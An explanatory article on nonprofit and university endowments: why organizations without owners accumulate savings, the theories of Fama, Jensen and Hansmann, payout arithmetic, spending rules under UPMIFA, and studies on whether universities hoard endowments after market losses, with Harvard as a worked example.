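# Excess endowments in nonprofits and what they show about organizations without owners

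## What it means for an organization to have no owner

A nonprofit organization may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus to the people who control it. Universities, hospitals, museums, charitable foundations and churches are commonly nonprofits. They have no owners, meaning that they hold land, buildings and investments in their own names, and no person has a right to what is left after they pay their bills. Some have become very rich, and lawmakers, economists and donors have argued for decades over whether they hold more than their work requires and who, if anyone, could make them spend more.

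### What owners do in a company

A company pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and whatever remains belongs to its shareholders. Economists call a person with a right to that remainder a residual claimant. Shareholders take the risk that nothing will remain. They can press the company to pay them any surplus as dividends, and they elect the directors, who hire and fire the managers. They can also sell their shares if they dislike how things are going.

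*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that shareholders' ability to sell their shares helps govern a company. Fama and Jensen observed that in any big organization, the people who make the decisions bear little of the financial consequence. This leads to agency costs, the losses that arise when those who run an organization serve their own ends instead of the purpose they were entrusted with. The usual remedy is to have managers propose and carry out decisions while a board approves them and watches the results. But a board can side with the managers. If the company's shares trade freely, the share price then tends to fall, which everyone can see, and an outsider can buy up the shares or win over the shareholders' votes and replace the board. Fama and Jensen called the takeover market an "external court of last resort", and they thought it explained why company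 boards can include so many of the company's own managers. A company with a lot of idle cash risks such a takeover, because a bidder who gains control can pay the cash out.

### Who stands in for the owner

In a nonprofit nobody holds a tradable right to the surplus, so an unhappy outsider cannot buy control, and there are usually no shareholders to vote the board out. Fama and Jensen argued that nonprofit boards differ from company boards for this reason. Managers rarely have a vote on them. Most members contribute substantial money or time and draw no pay, which gives other donors some assurance that they take the job seriously. Boards often choose their own new members. University trustees may know little about teaching or research, so they rely on reports from faculty committees and on outside reviewers. Universities also generally appoint deans, provosts and presidents for fixed terms,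 so that they are reviewed at the end of each term even if nobody asks for a review.

The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-financed nonprofit Fama and Jensen knew of without a board of important donors who had real control. Its parish councils only advise. Fama and Jensen suggested that the terms of a priest's career partly substitute for such a board. A celibate priest has no family whose material interests compete with those of the donors, and because his training is of little use to other employers, his living depends on the survival of the Church.

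Fama and Jensen infer that arrangements this widespread must protect donors tolerably well, because otherwise organizations with better ones would have displaced them. They did not measure how well such boards guard the money. A board that picks its own successors is a weak check if it starts out complacent.

Donors also have a check on managers, since they can stop giving. It is weaker than that of mutual fund investors, who can redeem their shares on demand and so take money out of the managers' hands. Donors generally cannot get back what they have already given. Students and patients can take their fees elsewhere, but that too affects only future income.

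Both of these checks weaken as savings grow. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, pointed out that a nonprofit with almost no reserves must spend all its income on its basic work, which leaves little for anyone to divert. A nonprofit with a large fund can carry on for years after its donors have lost patience. One of their examples was the Bishop Estate, a Hawaiian charitable trust dating from 1884 that held $10 billion by 1997. Its five trustees steered money into political donations and into companies that trustees owned. Fisman and Hubbard reported that a journalist exposed the affair, and they counted the press as a watchdog alongside the government. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, polices executive pay at charities, while state attorneys general bring most of the legal actions, though their powers and staff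 vary widely.

### Why the law forbids payouts to insiders

The law forbids a nonprofit from paying its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard account of this rule in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which uses a theory of "contract failure" to explain why anybody would prefer to deal with an organization that cannot pay out profit. Ordinary markets work well when buyers can compare offers, settle terms, and check afterwards that they got what they paid for, but some purchases do not allow this. Someone who gives $100 to feed hungry people in another country never meets them and cannot tell whether the money bought any food. A family choosing a nursing home for a frail parent can judge what it is buying only a little better. In such cases, the owner of a business could quietly deliver less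 and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do this because they may not keep the difference as profit, though they may still draw salaries that are reasonable for their work.

Fama and Jensen, approaching the question from finance, reached a similar conclusion. If a charity had shareholders, they would have a claim on any money it didn't spend, and a contract fixing their share would do little to reassure donors. Eliminating these residual claims removes the conflict between shareholders and donors, but managers are still tempted to take money for themselves, which is why Fama and Jensen put so much weight on boards.

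Hansmann's theory has many critics. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply, argued that it conflates donors with customers, who need different things, and that contract failure helps explain nonprofits funded by gifts but confuses the analysis of those that serve their own paying members. *Agents Without Principals* disputed the contrast with business, arguing that firms with and without owners have come to behave alike because both depend on whoever supplies their resources, imitate their peers and build up slack. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concluded that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than businesses, and that it is a mistake to compare what a nonprofit manager and a business manager would each gain personally from cheating. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, find that existing theories do not explain why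 nonprofits thrive without shareholder control, and propose that purpose can substitute for that control.

These disputes are about whether the rule makes nonprofits honest, but the growth of savings depends on what the rule legally requires, which the disputes don't address. The rule bars insiders from taking the surplus but doesn't require anyone to spend it. A nonprofit with money left at the end of the year can expand its services, lower its prices, raise salaries within reason, or keep the money. US private foundations must spend a minimum share of their assets each year. Public charities, a much larger category that includes most private universities, nonprofit hospitals and museums, have no such requirement (Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, 2025, *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*).

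It is prudent for a nonprofit to keep some of its surplus. In a bad year, a company's shareholders absorb the loss. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Fisman and Hubbard argue that it must either draw on its savings or do less for the people it serves. Their example is a church soup kitchen in upper Manhattan. The stock market's fall in 2000 and 2001 raised demand for meals while leaving donors with less to give.

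### Endowments, restrictions and payouts

An endowment is a body of invested assets that an organization holds to support its work over many years. The word covers money held on quite different terms, which the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024) set out for charities filing their annual return:

- A permanent endowment comes from gifts whose donors require the organization to keep the principal invested for ever and to spend only the income.
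- A term endowment also comes from restricted gifts, but it lasts for a fixed period or until some event occurs.
- A board-designated fund, or quasi-endowment, is money that the board itself has decided to treat as endowment. The board can decide to spend it at any time.

University officials who say donor restrictions limit their spending may therefore be right about permanent and term endowments, but the argument does not apply to board-designated funds.

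A donor restriction is any condition a donor sets on what an organization may spend a gift on, or when. Restrictions can limit spending less than they seem to. Fisman and Hubbard observed that the universities and hospitals that hold most of the restricted money can generally borrow against it and pay the interest from its income, and they doubted that the ban on spending principal constrains these organizations. They therefore defined an organization's endowment as everything it owns minus everything it owes. This measure is far broader than the one on the tax form, so figures based on the two are not comparable.

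The payout rate is the amount spent from a fund in a year divided by the fund's value. It averaged 4.9 percent among US colleges and universities in the year to June 2025, according to the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, an annual survey by the association of university business officers and an investment manager for nonprofits.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

The tax form also contains the bookkeeping behind an endowment's growth. The balance at the end of the year equals the balance at the start, plus new contributions, plus investment gains (or minus losses), minus the money spent on grants, scholarships, facilities and programs, minus administrative costs. Leave out new gifts, count the return after costs and inflation, and this reduces to one line:

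fund next year = fund this year × (1 + *r* − *p*)

Here *r* is the real return and *p* the payout rate, both as shares of the fund at the start of the year. After *n* years at constant rates the fund has multiplied by (1 + *r* − *p*) to the power *n*. What counts is the gap between the two rates, and the gap compounds. Take a fund of $1 billion that earns a steady 5 percent above inflation for 50 years:

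| Payout rate | Fund after 50 years | Payout in year 1 | Payout in year 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.69 billion | $30 million | $81 million |
| 4% | $1.64 billion | $40 million | $66 million |
| 5% | $1.00 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| 7% | $0.36 billion | $70 million | $25 million |

All amounts are in today's dollars. Paying out 3 percent instead of 4 percent leaves the fund more than a billion dollars larger by the end. If a board keeps payouts a little below returns and no owner asks for the difference, the fund will keep growing under the same policy, even if no one plans or wants a larger one.

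The last two columns show why some people defend such a policy. The fund that pays 3 percent spends much less at first than the fund that pays 7 percent, but after about 21 years it spends more every year. Which policy is better depends on how one weighs present needs against later ones, and the formula does not determine that weighting. An endowment is excessive if it is larger than one would predict from the organization's costs, risks and plans, so growth alone does not make it excessive. Researchers have to choose how to make that prediction in each study.

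Actual returns are less steady than 5 percent a year, and the gap is not always positive. In the university survey, returns averaged 7.7 percent a year before inflation over the ten years to June 2025. After a payout of 4.9 percent, 2.8 points remained, slightly less than the roughly 3 percent a year by which US consumer prices rose. At those rates, a university fund that received no gifts would about hold its value. *Investment Returns and Distribution Policies of Non-Profit Endowment Funds* (Dahiya and Yermack, 2018) used tax filings from 35,755 nonprofits of all kinds for 2009 to 2018 and judged most payout policies more cautious than this, with rates below the funds' expected long-run returns. It said such policies would tend to make endowments "grow without limit". That conclusion was based on expected returns, but the typical fund invested poorly over those ten years. The median return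 was 2.57 percent a year and the median payout 1.73 percent, a gap too small to keep up with inflation.

### How common endowments are

Most nonprofits have no endowment. Lo and colleagues found endowments at 10.6 percent of the US organizations in their tax data for 2008 to 2020. The share ranged from 7.5 percent of religious organizations to 70.4 percent of higher education institutions, and the median endowment held about $1 million.

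A small number of very large funds hold most of the money. In Dahiya and Yermack's data, funds above $100 million made up 3.1 percent of the observations and held 77.5 percent of the assets, while funds below $1 million made up 47.8 percent and held 0.6 percent. The largest balance was Harvard University's, at $36.4 billion in 2016. The total for 2018 was $776 billion, nearly two-thirds of it in education. That total excludes most churches, which don't have to file, and grant-making foundations, which file a different form.

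University endowments are just as unequal in size. The 657 institutions in the 2025 survey held $944.3 billion, an average of about $1.4 billion each, but the median was $253.6 million. In the previous year's survey, NACUBO and Commonfund's *2024 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* (2025), institutions with endowments under $1 billion made up 78 percent of respondents and held 14 percent of the money.

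## Why universities hold endowments and how large they should be

Most of the debate over the purpose of endowments concerns universities, which hold much of the money. *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (Hansmann 1990) collects the proposed justifications and checks them against the historical record, mainly that of Yale, where Hansmann taught.

He thought the practice was odd compared with that of companies, which borrow much of the capital they need. He roughly guessed that Yale's land, buildings and collections were worth about $2 billion in 1988. Yale also held $2.1 billion in investments, so its net assets were about twice the value of everything it used for teaching and research. Donors had not required all this saving, since university boards had themselves chosen to set aside about a third of the average endowment. Each dollar saved meant a dollar less for current research and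 teaching, or a dollar more in tuition.

### Fairness between generations

Trustees expect their university to exist indefinitely, so they can argue that today's students have no right to use up money that later students will need just as much. The economist James Tobin gave the best-known version of this argument in 1974, when he wrote that trustees are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". On this view, they should spend only what the fund can sustain indefinitely after inflation, which means a payout rate equal to the real return. They should also ignore gifts not yet received, and expand the university's activities only once the money is in hand. Hansmann pointed out that Tobin was describing how trustees think and did not clearly endorse it.

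Hansmann found the argument unpersuasive. If the economy keeps growing as it has, future students will on average be richer than today's, so saving for them moves money from a poorer generation to a richer one. A university whose only goal was equity between generations would instead borrow against its buildings now and let later students repay the debt through higher tuition, as far as competition from other universities allowed.

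A better case for saving rests on efficiency. Over the sixty years before he wrote, university endowments earned about 4 percent a year after inflation, while US output per person grew by about 2 percent. At those rates, a dollar saved becomes almost four dollars in 35 years, when students are about twice as rich. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, the four dollars do about twice as much good as the original dollar would have. If it does only a quarter as much good, saving gains nothing. The case depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and on returns staying well above growth.

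Hansmann accepted the logic but doubted that it supported what universities do. Universities can foresee much of their future gift income, and the more they expect, the less they need to save now. A university may also decline, or lose students to better ways of teaching, and its savings would then do less good. Hansmann argued that if education will cost more later, universities have reason to buy more of it now, whereas some defenders say the fund must grow to keep up with rising costs. Teaching and research are also investments that yield benefits over decades, so saving a dollar helps future generations only if it earns a higher return in stocks and bonds than it would by educating an undergraduate or adding books to the library.

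*Why are University Endowments Large and Risky?* (Gilbert and Hrdlicka, 2017) argues that universities also don't invest as if they believed in generational fairness. Trustees who refuse to favor one generation over another should avoid risk, because a risky portfolio lets the present generation spend more and leaves later ones to bear the risk. Yet universities put more than 75 percent of their endowments into risky assets. Another weakness of Tobin's rule is that it gives no target for size. Trustees satisfy it by keeping what they inherit, whether that is $100 million or $50 billion.

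### A buffer against bad years

A university has more reason than a company to save for bad years. It cannot sell shares, and its specialized buildings make poor collateral. It also cannot easily dismiss tenured professors, and it must keep teaching the students it has admitted. Large gifts arrive irregularly, so it also makes sense to spread the spending over several years.

To see how much protection an endowment gives, Hansmann imagined that the federal government stopped all its payments to Yale, about a quarter of the university's budget. In 1986 Yale's endowment was 4.4 times its annual budget. It could have replaced those payments and kept up its usual payout for twenty years, or for about eight years using only the part free of donor restrictions.

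Yale hardly used its endowment as a cushion when trouble came in the 1970s. Private demand fell, government support stopped growing and energy costs jumped. Yale held its budget roughly flat in real terms, and from 1971 to 1980 it drew an average of only 2.2 percent of the endowment a year, net of new gifts. This evidence isn't decisive, because share prices were also falling and it was a bad time to sell. By 1982 the endowment had lost 46 percent of its 1969 value after inflation.

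The usual spending rules also make the endowment less useful as a buffer. If a university spends a fixed percentage of its endowment each year, it has to cut its budget when markets fall. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) found that after losses, universities cut payouts even below the level set by their own stated policies.

### Tax advantages and donors' wishes

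Universities have long paid little or no tax on their investment returns, although the richest US ones now pay a federal endowment tax. A graduate who plans to leave money to her university can therefore provide it with more by giving early. If her investments earn 4 percent after tax and the university's earn 5 percent, $1,000 grows over 30 years to about $3,200 if she keeps it and $4,300 if the university invests it. This works only if the university saves the gift. Hansmann thought the tax exemption might well encourage saving, but it cannot be the original reason for endowments, because Harvard and Yale were building substantial ones by the middle of the nineteenth century, long before the United States had lasting income taxes.

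Many donors also want their gifts to last, and a permanent fund offers them what he called "personal immortality". A university may save even unrestricted gifts to reassure these donors. A lasting gift does little harm while the donor is alive and can agree to change its purpose, but after the donor dies, the purpose may become obsolete and the university has nobody to negotiate a change with.

Hansmann doubted that donors' wishes explain all the saving. Most large foundations keep their capital intact, although few of their founders required it and the foundations have no further gifts to attract. Donors can stop a university from saving too little by delaying their gifts or restricting them to endowment, but they have much less power to stop it from saving too much. If a graduate insists that Harvard spend her gift at once, Harvard can spend it and save other money that it would have spent,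 and she is unlikely to respond by giving to Yale.

### Reputation and independence

Graduates benefit from their university's reputation for the rest of their lives, so as students they may be willing to pay a little more to protect it. Its traditions also take generations to build, and nobody could recreate them after a bankruptcy. Hansmann took these arguments seriously but noted that it was hard to find a once-prominent private university that had disappeared through financial hardship. A university might also protect its reputation better by hiring good professors than by saving.

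The argument that endowments protect universities' independence has more historical support. Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800, and Yale received substantial sums from Connecticut's. Legislators sometimes cut this funding when the universities resisted their views, often on religion. After public funding ended in the early nineteenth century, both universities solicited private gifts and built endowments, which supplied more than 40 percent of their income by the 1840s. They no longer depended on the legislatures, but they came under the influence of their donors, who in Harvard's case were Boston's business elite.

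Universities' behavior in the twentieth century fits the argument less well. If they had feared dependence on the government, they would presumably have saved more as federal funding grew. But Yale's endowment fell from 14 times its budget in 1945 to three times in 1975. Independence also isn't always good for a university, since it can shelter what Hansmann, citing Adam Smith, called "irrelevance and sloth".

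Hansmann considered generational fairness a weaker reason for endowments than having a financial buffer, protecting a university's long-term reputation, preserving intellectual freedom, and passing on values that a later generation might not pay for. He was not convinced that any of these reasons explained the endowments he saw, and suspected that habit and trustees' outlook played a large part. He declined to say whether endowments were too large. He advised against new legal limits for now, partly because even an excessive endowment is invested productively and so wastes less than it might seem to.

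Cuts in federal funding have since strengthened the argument that endowments protect universities' independence. In *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (2025), the legal scholar Allison Tait argued that the reasons for holding an endowment change with circumstances, and that universities should now use their endowments to protect themselves from a hostile government. She also considered large donors a threat, citing among others Marc Rowan, who campaigned successfully to oust the president of the University of Pennsylvania and demanded changes to its governance. Tait doubted that endowments would be enough, because research universities now depend so heavily on federal money.

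Harvard's recent experience partly supports the argument. It refused the government's terms, and in the year to June 2026 its federal research revenue fell by nearly 20 percent to $506 million, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Its legal fees reached about $210 million, up from about $20 million three years earlier, according to the Crimson's *Harvard’s Legal Bill Hits $210 Million as Fights With Trump Administration Continue* (2026). A university without reserves would have found the lost revenue and legal fees much harder to bear.

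But Harvard had other resources. It issued $750 million in bonds in April 2025, and its current-use gifts reached a record for the second year running, according to Blonigen (2026), in *Harvard Current-Use Gifts Rise 9 Percent to Record $684 Million*. In fiscal 2024, however, some major donors had paused or withdrawn gifts over Harvard's response to campus antisemitism, and total giving had fallen by $151 million. As in the nineteenth century, private money helped Harvard resist the government but left it exposed to pressure from its donors.

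Private equity and hedge fund managers held 3 percent of board seats at the top thirty private universities in 1989 and 17 percent in 2017, according to Tait's *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* (2026). Tait takes up Hansmann's suggestion that trustees from business treat the size of the endowment as a measure of success, which would make them reluctant to spend it even in an emergency.

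### Endowments and the university's own projects

Hansmann had found no account of a university's purpose that would make an endowment necessary. Hoxby (2012) proposed one in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*. In her model, a university invests in people and ideas much as a venture capitalist invests in young companies. It selects able students and charges them less than their education costs. Banks would not make such investments, because they cannot judge the talent and much of the benefit goes to the public. Hoxby argued that a university cannot take a share of its graduates' earnings, as a venture capitalist would take a share of profits, because such a contract would amount to forced labor, so it has to persuade graduates that they owe something to the next generation.

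Graduates will give more readily if they trust the university to stay good. A gift that the university must keep forever loses much of its value if the university decays and closes, so accepting such gifts gives its leaders a reason to maintain quality. But these gifts also reduce the university's flexibility, which makes each dollar less useful. Let *s* be the share of gifts that goes into endowment, *G*(*s*) the total that donors give, and *u*(*s*) the usefulness of each dollar. The university should choose the *s* that maximizes *u*(*s*) × *G*(*s*). Suppose it can raise $100 million with no endowment gifts, and each dollar is fully useful. With half the gifts in endowment, it might raise $160 million worth 80 cents on the dollar, or $128 million. With everything in endowment, it might raise $170 million worth 60 cents on the dollar, or $102 million, so half is the best of these three choices.

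This reasoning covers only money that donors have restricted, since board-designated funds commit a university to nothing.

The published version, Hoxby (2014), applied the model to endowment size. In the model, an endowment has no purpose apart from the university's investments in people and research, so a fixed rule such as spending 4.5 percent a year makes no sense. If a university's financial assets keep growing relative to its other assets, its leaders should suspect a mistake. The growth would be justified only if they expected much better projects later and could expand without exorbitant cost when those arrived, and Hoxby thought both conditions would seldom be met at once. The test is hard to apply because universities do not estimate what their teaching and research are worth as assets.

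*Why University Endowments are Large and Risky* (Gilbert 2015) summarizes a related model that Gilbert built with Christopher Hrdlicka. In the model, the size of the endowment depends on how productive the university's own projects are, as measured by the donations it raises for each unit of capital it puts into them. Leaders who care only about research and teaching fund these projects as long as they expect them to return more than the financial markets. The university keeps a small endowment as a reserve if its projects are productive and a larger one if they are poor, so a large endowment is a sign that it lacks productive projects.

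The average US research or baccalaureate university has an endowment worth more than three times its annual budget and receives more in donations each year than it pays out from the fund. A model in which university leaders care only about research and teaching does not produce endowments as large and risky as real ones. The model comes closer if leaders also value prestige or perks. Insiders then resist expanding the university, because expansion dilutes their claim on the donations, and the endowment can grow without limit. Donors' wishes or habit could also produce large funds, so the better fit does not prove that insiders are to blame.

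Gilbert offered another explanation for large endowments, which is that a uniform state law sets a 7 percent ceiling on yearly payouts. A university that cannot draw heavily on its endowment in a bad year needs a larger one. But Gilbert's model treats the ceiling as binding, when states can choose whether to adopt the provision and it creates only a presumption that higher spending is imprudent. The ceiling therefore probably explains less than the model suggests.

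Gilbert and Hrdlicka assumed that donors want research and teaching and do not value a large endowment for its own sake. Muermann and Smetters (2019), in *Optimal Endowment Investing*, argued that any charge of mismanagement must be judged against what donors want. In their model, each donor is tempted to leave the giving to others. If the university takes more investment risk, prudent donors give more to guard against a bad outcome, and this can leave all donors better off. In that case, a large endowment with a very safe portfolio serves its donors badly.

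The same standard can apply to size. Muermann and Smetters allow that some donors may take pride in a large fund, in which case a university that builds one is giving them what they want. But their result holds only if donors are well informed or can easily give elsewhere, and Hansmann's point about Harvard graduates suggests that many cannot easily give elsewhere. Taxpayers, who subsidize the gifts, may also want something different from what donors want.

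### Three yardsticks for one university

These theories imply different meanings of "too large". An endowment might be larger than the university needs to cover any plausible loss, larger than informed donors would want, or so large that the next dollar would do more good spent on the university's work than invested. The last two are very hard to measure, so people tend to use simpler benchmarks, or regressions that predict what similar organizations would hold.

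In *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, Blonigen and Lee (2026) reported that Harvard had an endowment of nearly $68 billion, revenue of $6.7 billion and a surplus of $100 million for the year to June 2026, which puts expenses at about $6.6 billion. The endowment would therefore cover about ten years of expenses with no other income and no investment returns. That is roughly three times the average Gilbert reported, and by this measure Harvard's endowment looks excessive.

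A buffer needs to be only as large as the loss it must absorb. Harvard's federal research revenue fell by about $120 million in 2026, less than 0.2 percent of its endowment. In a much worse case, Harvard would lose the remaining $506 million a year and its endowment would fall by 30 percent. Such a fall is plausible, since Gilbert and Hrdlicka estimate that most endowments lost 25 to 50 percent in the 2008 financial crisis. Harvard takes $2.6 billion a year from its endowment, nearly 40 percent of its revenue, so at the same payout rate it would lose another $780 million a year. The total gap would be about $1.3 billion a year.

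How long Harvard could fill that gap depends on donor restrictions. About 20 percent of its endowment income is unrestricted, according to Tait. If the same is true of the principal, Harvard would have about $9.5 billion to draw on after the fall. That would fill the gap and keep up the normal payout from this money for about six years, not counting investment returns. For a board that wanted to get through five such years, the endowment would be about the right size. If Harvard could use the restricted money too, for instance by borrowing against it, the endowment would last about fifteen years.

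The federal endowment tax measures endowments by assets per student. Harvard has about $2.7 million for each of its roughly 25,000 students, far more than most universities have. But this would not be enough to replace fees, grants and new gifts permanently. Harvard spends about $264,000 per student each year, including research, and would need $6.6 million per student to cover that at a payout rate of 4 percent.

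| Yardstick | Harvard, 2026 | Benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of expenses covered | About 10 | About 3, the average for research and baccalaureate universities | Too large |
| Years of a severe loss covered, unrestricted money only | About 6 | 5, a board's chosen safety margin | About right |
| Assets per student | About $2.7 million | $6.6 million, enough to pay all costs for ever | Too small |

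## How payouts are set and what happens to them when markets move

A university has much more control over its endowment's payouts than over its returns. Most universities set the payout with a spending rule, a formula they adopt themselves and can change or override. The president usually has some influence over it. Brown and colleagues reported that the president sits on the investment committee of more than two-thirds of university endowments, and that most universities keep direct control of spending even when a committee chooses the investments.

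### Two common spending rules

Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, describe six kinds of rule. The simplest pays out a fixed share of the fund's value at the start of the year. About three-quarters of endowments use a smoothing rule, which pays out a fixed share, often 5 percent, of the fund's average value over several years, usually three:

payout = *p* × (*V*₀ + *V*₁ + *V*₂) ÷ 3

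Here *p* is the fixed share, *V*₀ is the fund's value at the start of this year, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are its values one and two years earlier.

Other universities use a hybrid rule, which mixes last year's payout with a target share of the fund's current value:

payout = *w* × last year's payout × (1 + inflation) + (1 − *w*) × *p* × *V*₀

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more closely this year's payout follows last year's. In one common version, *w* is one half, a three-year average replaces *V*₀, and an index of colleges' own costs measures inflation. Almost 90 percent of universities use one of these three kinds of rule. The rest pay out a share of their investment income, raise last year's payout by a set percentage, or decide afresh each year.

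Suppose a fund has stood at $1 billion for some years and then falls to $750 million in a single year. Ignore inflation. Under a 5 percent rule with a three-year average, the payout during the year of the fall is still $50 million, because the rule uses values known when the year began. At the start of the next year the average is $917 million, and 5 percent of that is $45.8 million. If the university pays less than $45.8 million, it is making a cut beyond its rule. If the fund then stays at $750 million, the rules give these payouts, in millions of dollars:

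| Rule | Year of the fall | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | 50.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 5% of three-year average | 50.0 | 45.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 |
| Hybrid, *w* = 0.5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| Hybrid, *w* = 0.8 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 43.9 |

All four rules eventually bring the payout to $37.5 million, but at different speeds. Under the hybrid rule, the gap between the payout and its final level is multiplied by *w* each year, so with *w* at 0.8 about half of the gap remains after three years. This delay gives the university time to adjust its budget, but in the meantime the fund pays out well above the rule's 5 percent. A payout of $45.8 million, for example, is 6.1 percent of a $750 million fund.

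When markets rise, the delay helps the fund grow faster because payouts lag behind its value. If a fund grows by 7 percent a year, a 5 percent rule with a three-year average pays out only about 4.7 percent of the fund's current value. A university that follows its rule exactly therefore spends less than the headline rate during a long rise in the markets.

### What state law requires

State law limits how much a university may spend from funds that donors gave as endowment. For decades most states followed a 1972 model act, which 47 states had adopted, according to the New Jersey Law Revision Commission. The act let a board spend a fund's growth only above the fund's "historic dollar value", the total of the original gifts. If donors had given $1 million and a market fall left the fund at $900,000, there was no growth to spend. The limit did not cover board-designated funds, according to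 the drafters' note that the Wisconsin Legislature printed with the act.

The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law, replaced the older act and dropped historic dollar value. Brown and colleagues counted 43 states that had adopted it by 2012. The Colorado Code's version, *Appropriation for Expenditure of Accumulation of Endowment Fund* (2022), lets an institution spend or accumulate as much of a fund as it determines is prudent for the fund's uses, benefits, purposes and duration, subject to any intent the donor expressed in the gift agreement. A board can therefore keep spending from a fund that has fallen below the value of the original gifts.

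The act tells boards to weigh seven factors where they are relevant:

- how long the fund should last, and its preservation
- the purposes of the institution and of the fund
- general economic conditions
- the possible effect of inflation or deflation
- the expected total return on the investments
- the institution's other resources
- its investment policy

It does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so boards with very different payout rates can all claim to have been prudent.

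The 7 percent limit in Gilbert's model is an optional part of the act. Under the Utah Code's *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*, spending more than 7 percent of a fund's average value over at least three years is presumed imprudent, but the board can rebut that presumption by showing that it had good reasons. New Jersey's commission recommended adopting the act without this provision. In the example above, 7 percent of the three-year average is about $64 million, so the university could pay out 40 percent more than its own rule sets before the presumption applied.

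UPMIFA sets no minimum payout, though a board may have to defend spending above a specific rate.

### Evidence that universities cut payouts after losses

Since the law leaves so much to boards, it matters whether they follow their own rules. Brown and colleagues tested this with data on just over 200 US doctoral universities, which accounted for 94 percent of all spending by such universities. The data run from 1986 to 2009, with payouts from 1993, and include the market falls of 2001–2002 and 2008–2009. In the second fall, the average endowment lost 19.7 percent in one academic year.

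A loss hurts a university more if it depends heavily on its endowment. Their measure of a financial shock takes this into account:

shock = investment return × (endowment ÷ the university's annual costs)

If a university's endowment is worth half its annual costs, a 20 percent loss on the endowment equals 10 percent of a year's budget, a shock of −0.10. If the endowment is worth three times annual costs, the same percentage loss equals 60 percent of a year's budget, a shock of −0.60. The researchers estimated the effects of gains and losses separately, and compared each university with others of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year. Northwestern University, for instance, serves as a comparison for the University of Chicago.

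A 10 percent investment loss reduced universities' endowment payouts in the same year by about 8 to 11 percent, depending on the controls. A 10 percent gain raised them by only 1 to 3 percent, an effect that was at most weakly significant. If universities used their endowments to smooth spending, payouts would barely change in the year of a shock, and gains and losses would eventually have equal and opposite effects. Payouts also did not respond in any consistent way to changes in government funding, whereas universities using their endowments as insurance would draw more when government grants or other income fell.

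The most direct test used 69 universities whose exact spending rules were known. After a loss equal to 10 percent of the university's annual budget, these universities paid out about half a percentage point less of the endowment than their rules specified. They did not pay out measurably more after gains. Suppose the $1 billion fund belongs to a university that also costs $1 billion a year to run. If the estimate holds for a loss as large as $250 million, the university would pay out $12 million to $14 million less than the $50 million its rule sets for the year of the loss. The estimate for all the universities, which compares them with each other and not with their rules, implies a smaller cut of $4 million to $5 million.

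These cuts are relative to the payout one would otherwise expect. When a fund shrinks, the rule raises the payout rate, so a university can pay out less than its rule prescribes and still pay out a larger share of the fund than it did the year before.

The old ban on spending below a gift's original value does not appear to have forced the cuts. The researchers reconstructed the value of each year's gifts since 1998, identified those below their original value, and recalculated what universities could legally have paid. The results hardly changed. The ban had never applied to board-designated funds, and universities typically did not raise the payout from those funds to compensate. Most states had also relaxed the ban by the 2008–2009 crisis.

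The researchers suspected that presidents did not want to leave a smaller endowment than they had inherited, so they compared each fund's value with its value when the current president took office. About 12 percent of the observations were within 10 percent of that starting value. In this group, a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget lowered the payout rate by 0.46 percentage points, while losses had no significant effect in the rest of the sample. The researchers left out each president's first year, and the results were similar when they left out all presidents with less than three years in office, so new presidents do not explain the pattern.

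Losses also led universities to employ fewer people than similar universities did. After a loss equal to 10 percent of the annual budget, the changes were as follows:

| Staff group | Change in numbers |
|---|---|
| Tenured and tenure-track faculty | −2.9% in the same year, a further −6.1% the next year |
| Support staff, such as secretaries | −6.5% in the same year |
| Maintenance staff | −4.3% in the same year |
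| Adjunct teachers | Too imprecise to tell |
| Administrators | No significant change |

The reductions could come from dismissals, unfilled vacancies or reduced hiring. The difference between faculty and administrators over two years was statistically significant, though part of the reason may be that administrators have less work that a university can easily postpone. Some job losses would have happened even if every university had followed its payout rule, because a smaller endowment means smaller payouts later. But faculty numbers immediately fell by 7.6 percent at universities with endowments near the president's starting value and by 3.4 percent at the others, which suggests that the extra cuts in payouts also led to job losses.

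Brown and colleagues call this behavior "endowment hoarding". Prudence could justify some of it but doesn't seem to explain all of it. A board that believed the $250 million was gone for good would have reason to cut the payout to $37.5 million at once instead of over three years. But it should then also raise payouts at once after gains it believes will last, and universities did not. It is also hard to see why prudence would matter only when the fund is close to the size the president inherited.

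### A study that found no difference between gains and losses

Rosen and Sappington (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. They had data on more than 700 universities and colleges of all kinds from 1987 to 2009, and their main estimate used 557 of them. They forecast each endowment's value from its values in the two previous years and defined a shock as the difference between the actual value and the forecast.

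Unexpected changes in an endowment's value had no significant effect on payouts in the same year. In the following year, an unexpected rise of 10 percent increased payouts by about 13 percent, and an unexpected fall of 10 percent reduced them by the same amount. This is roughly what one would expect from universities that follow smoothing rules. Rosen and Sappington concluded that the burden of proof now lay with those who accuse universities of hoarding.

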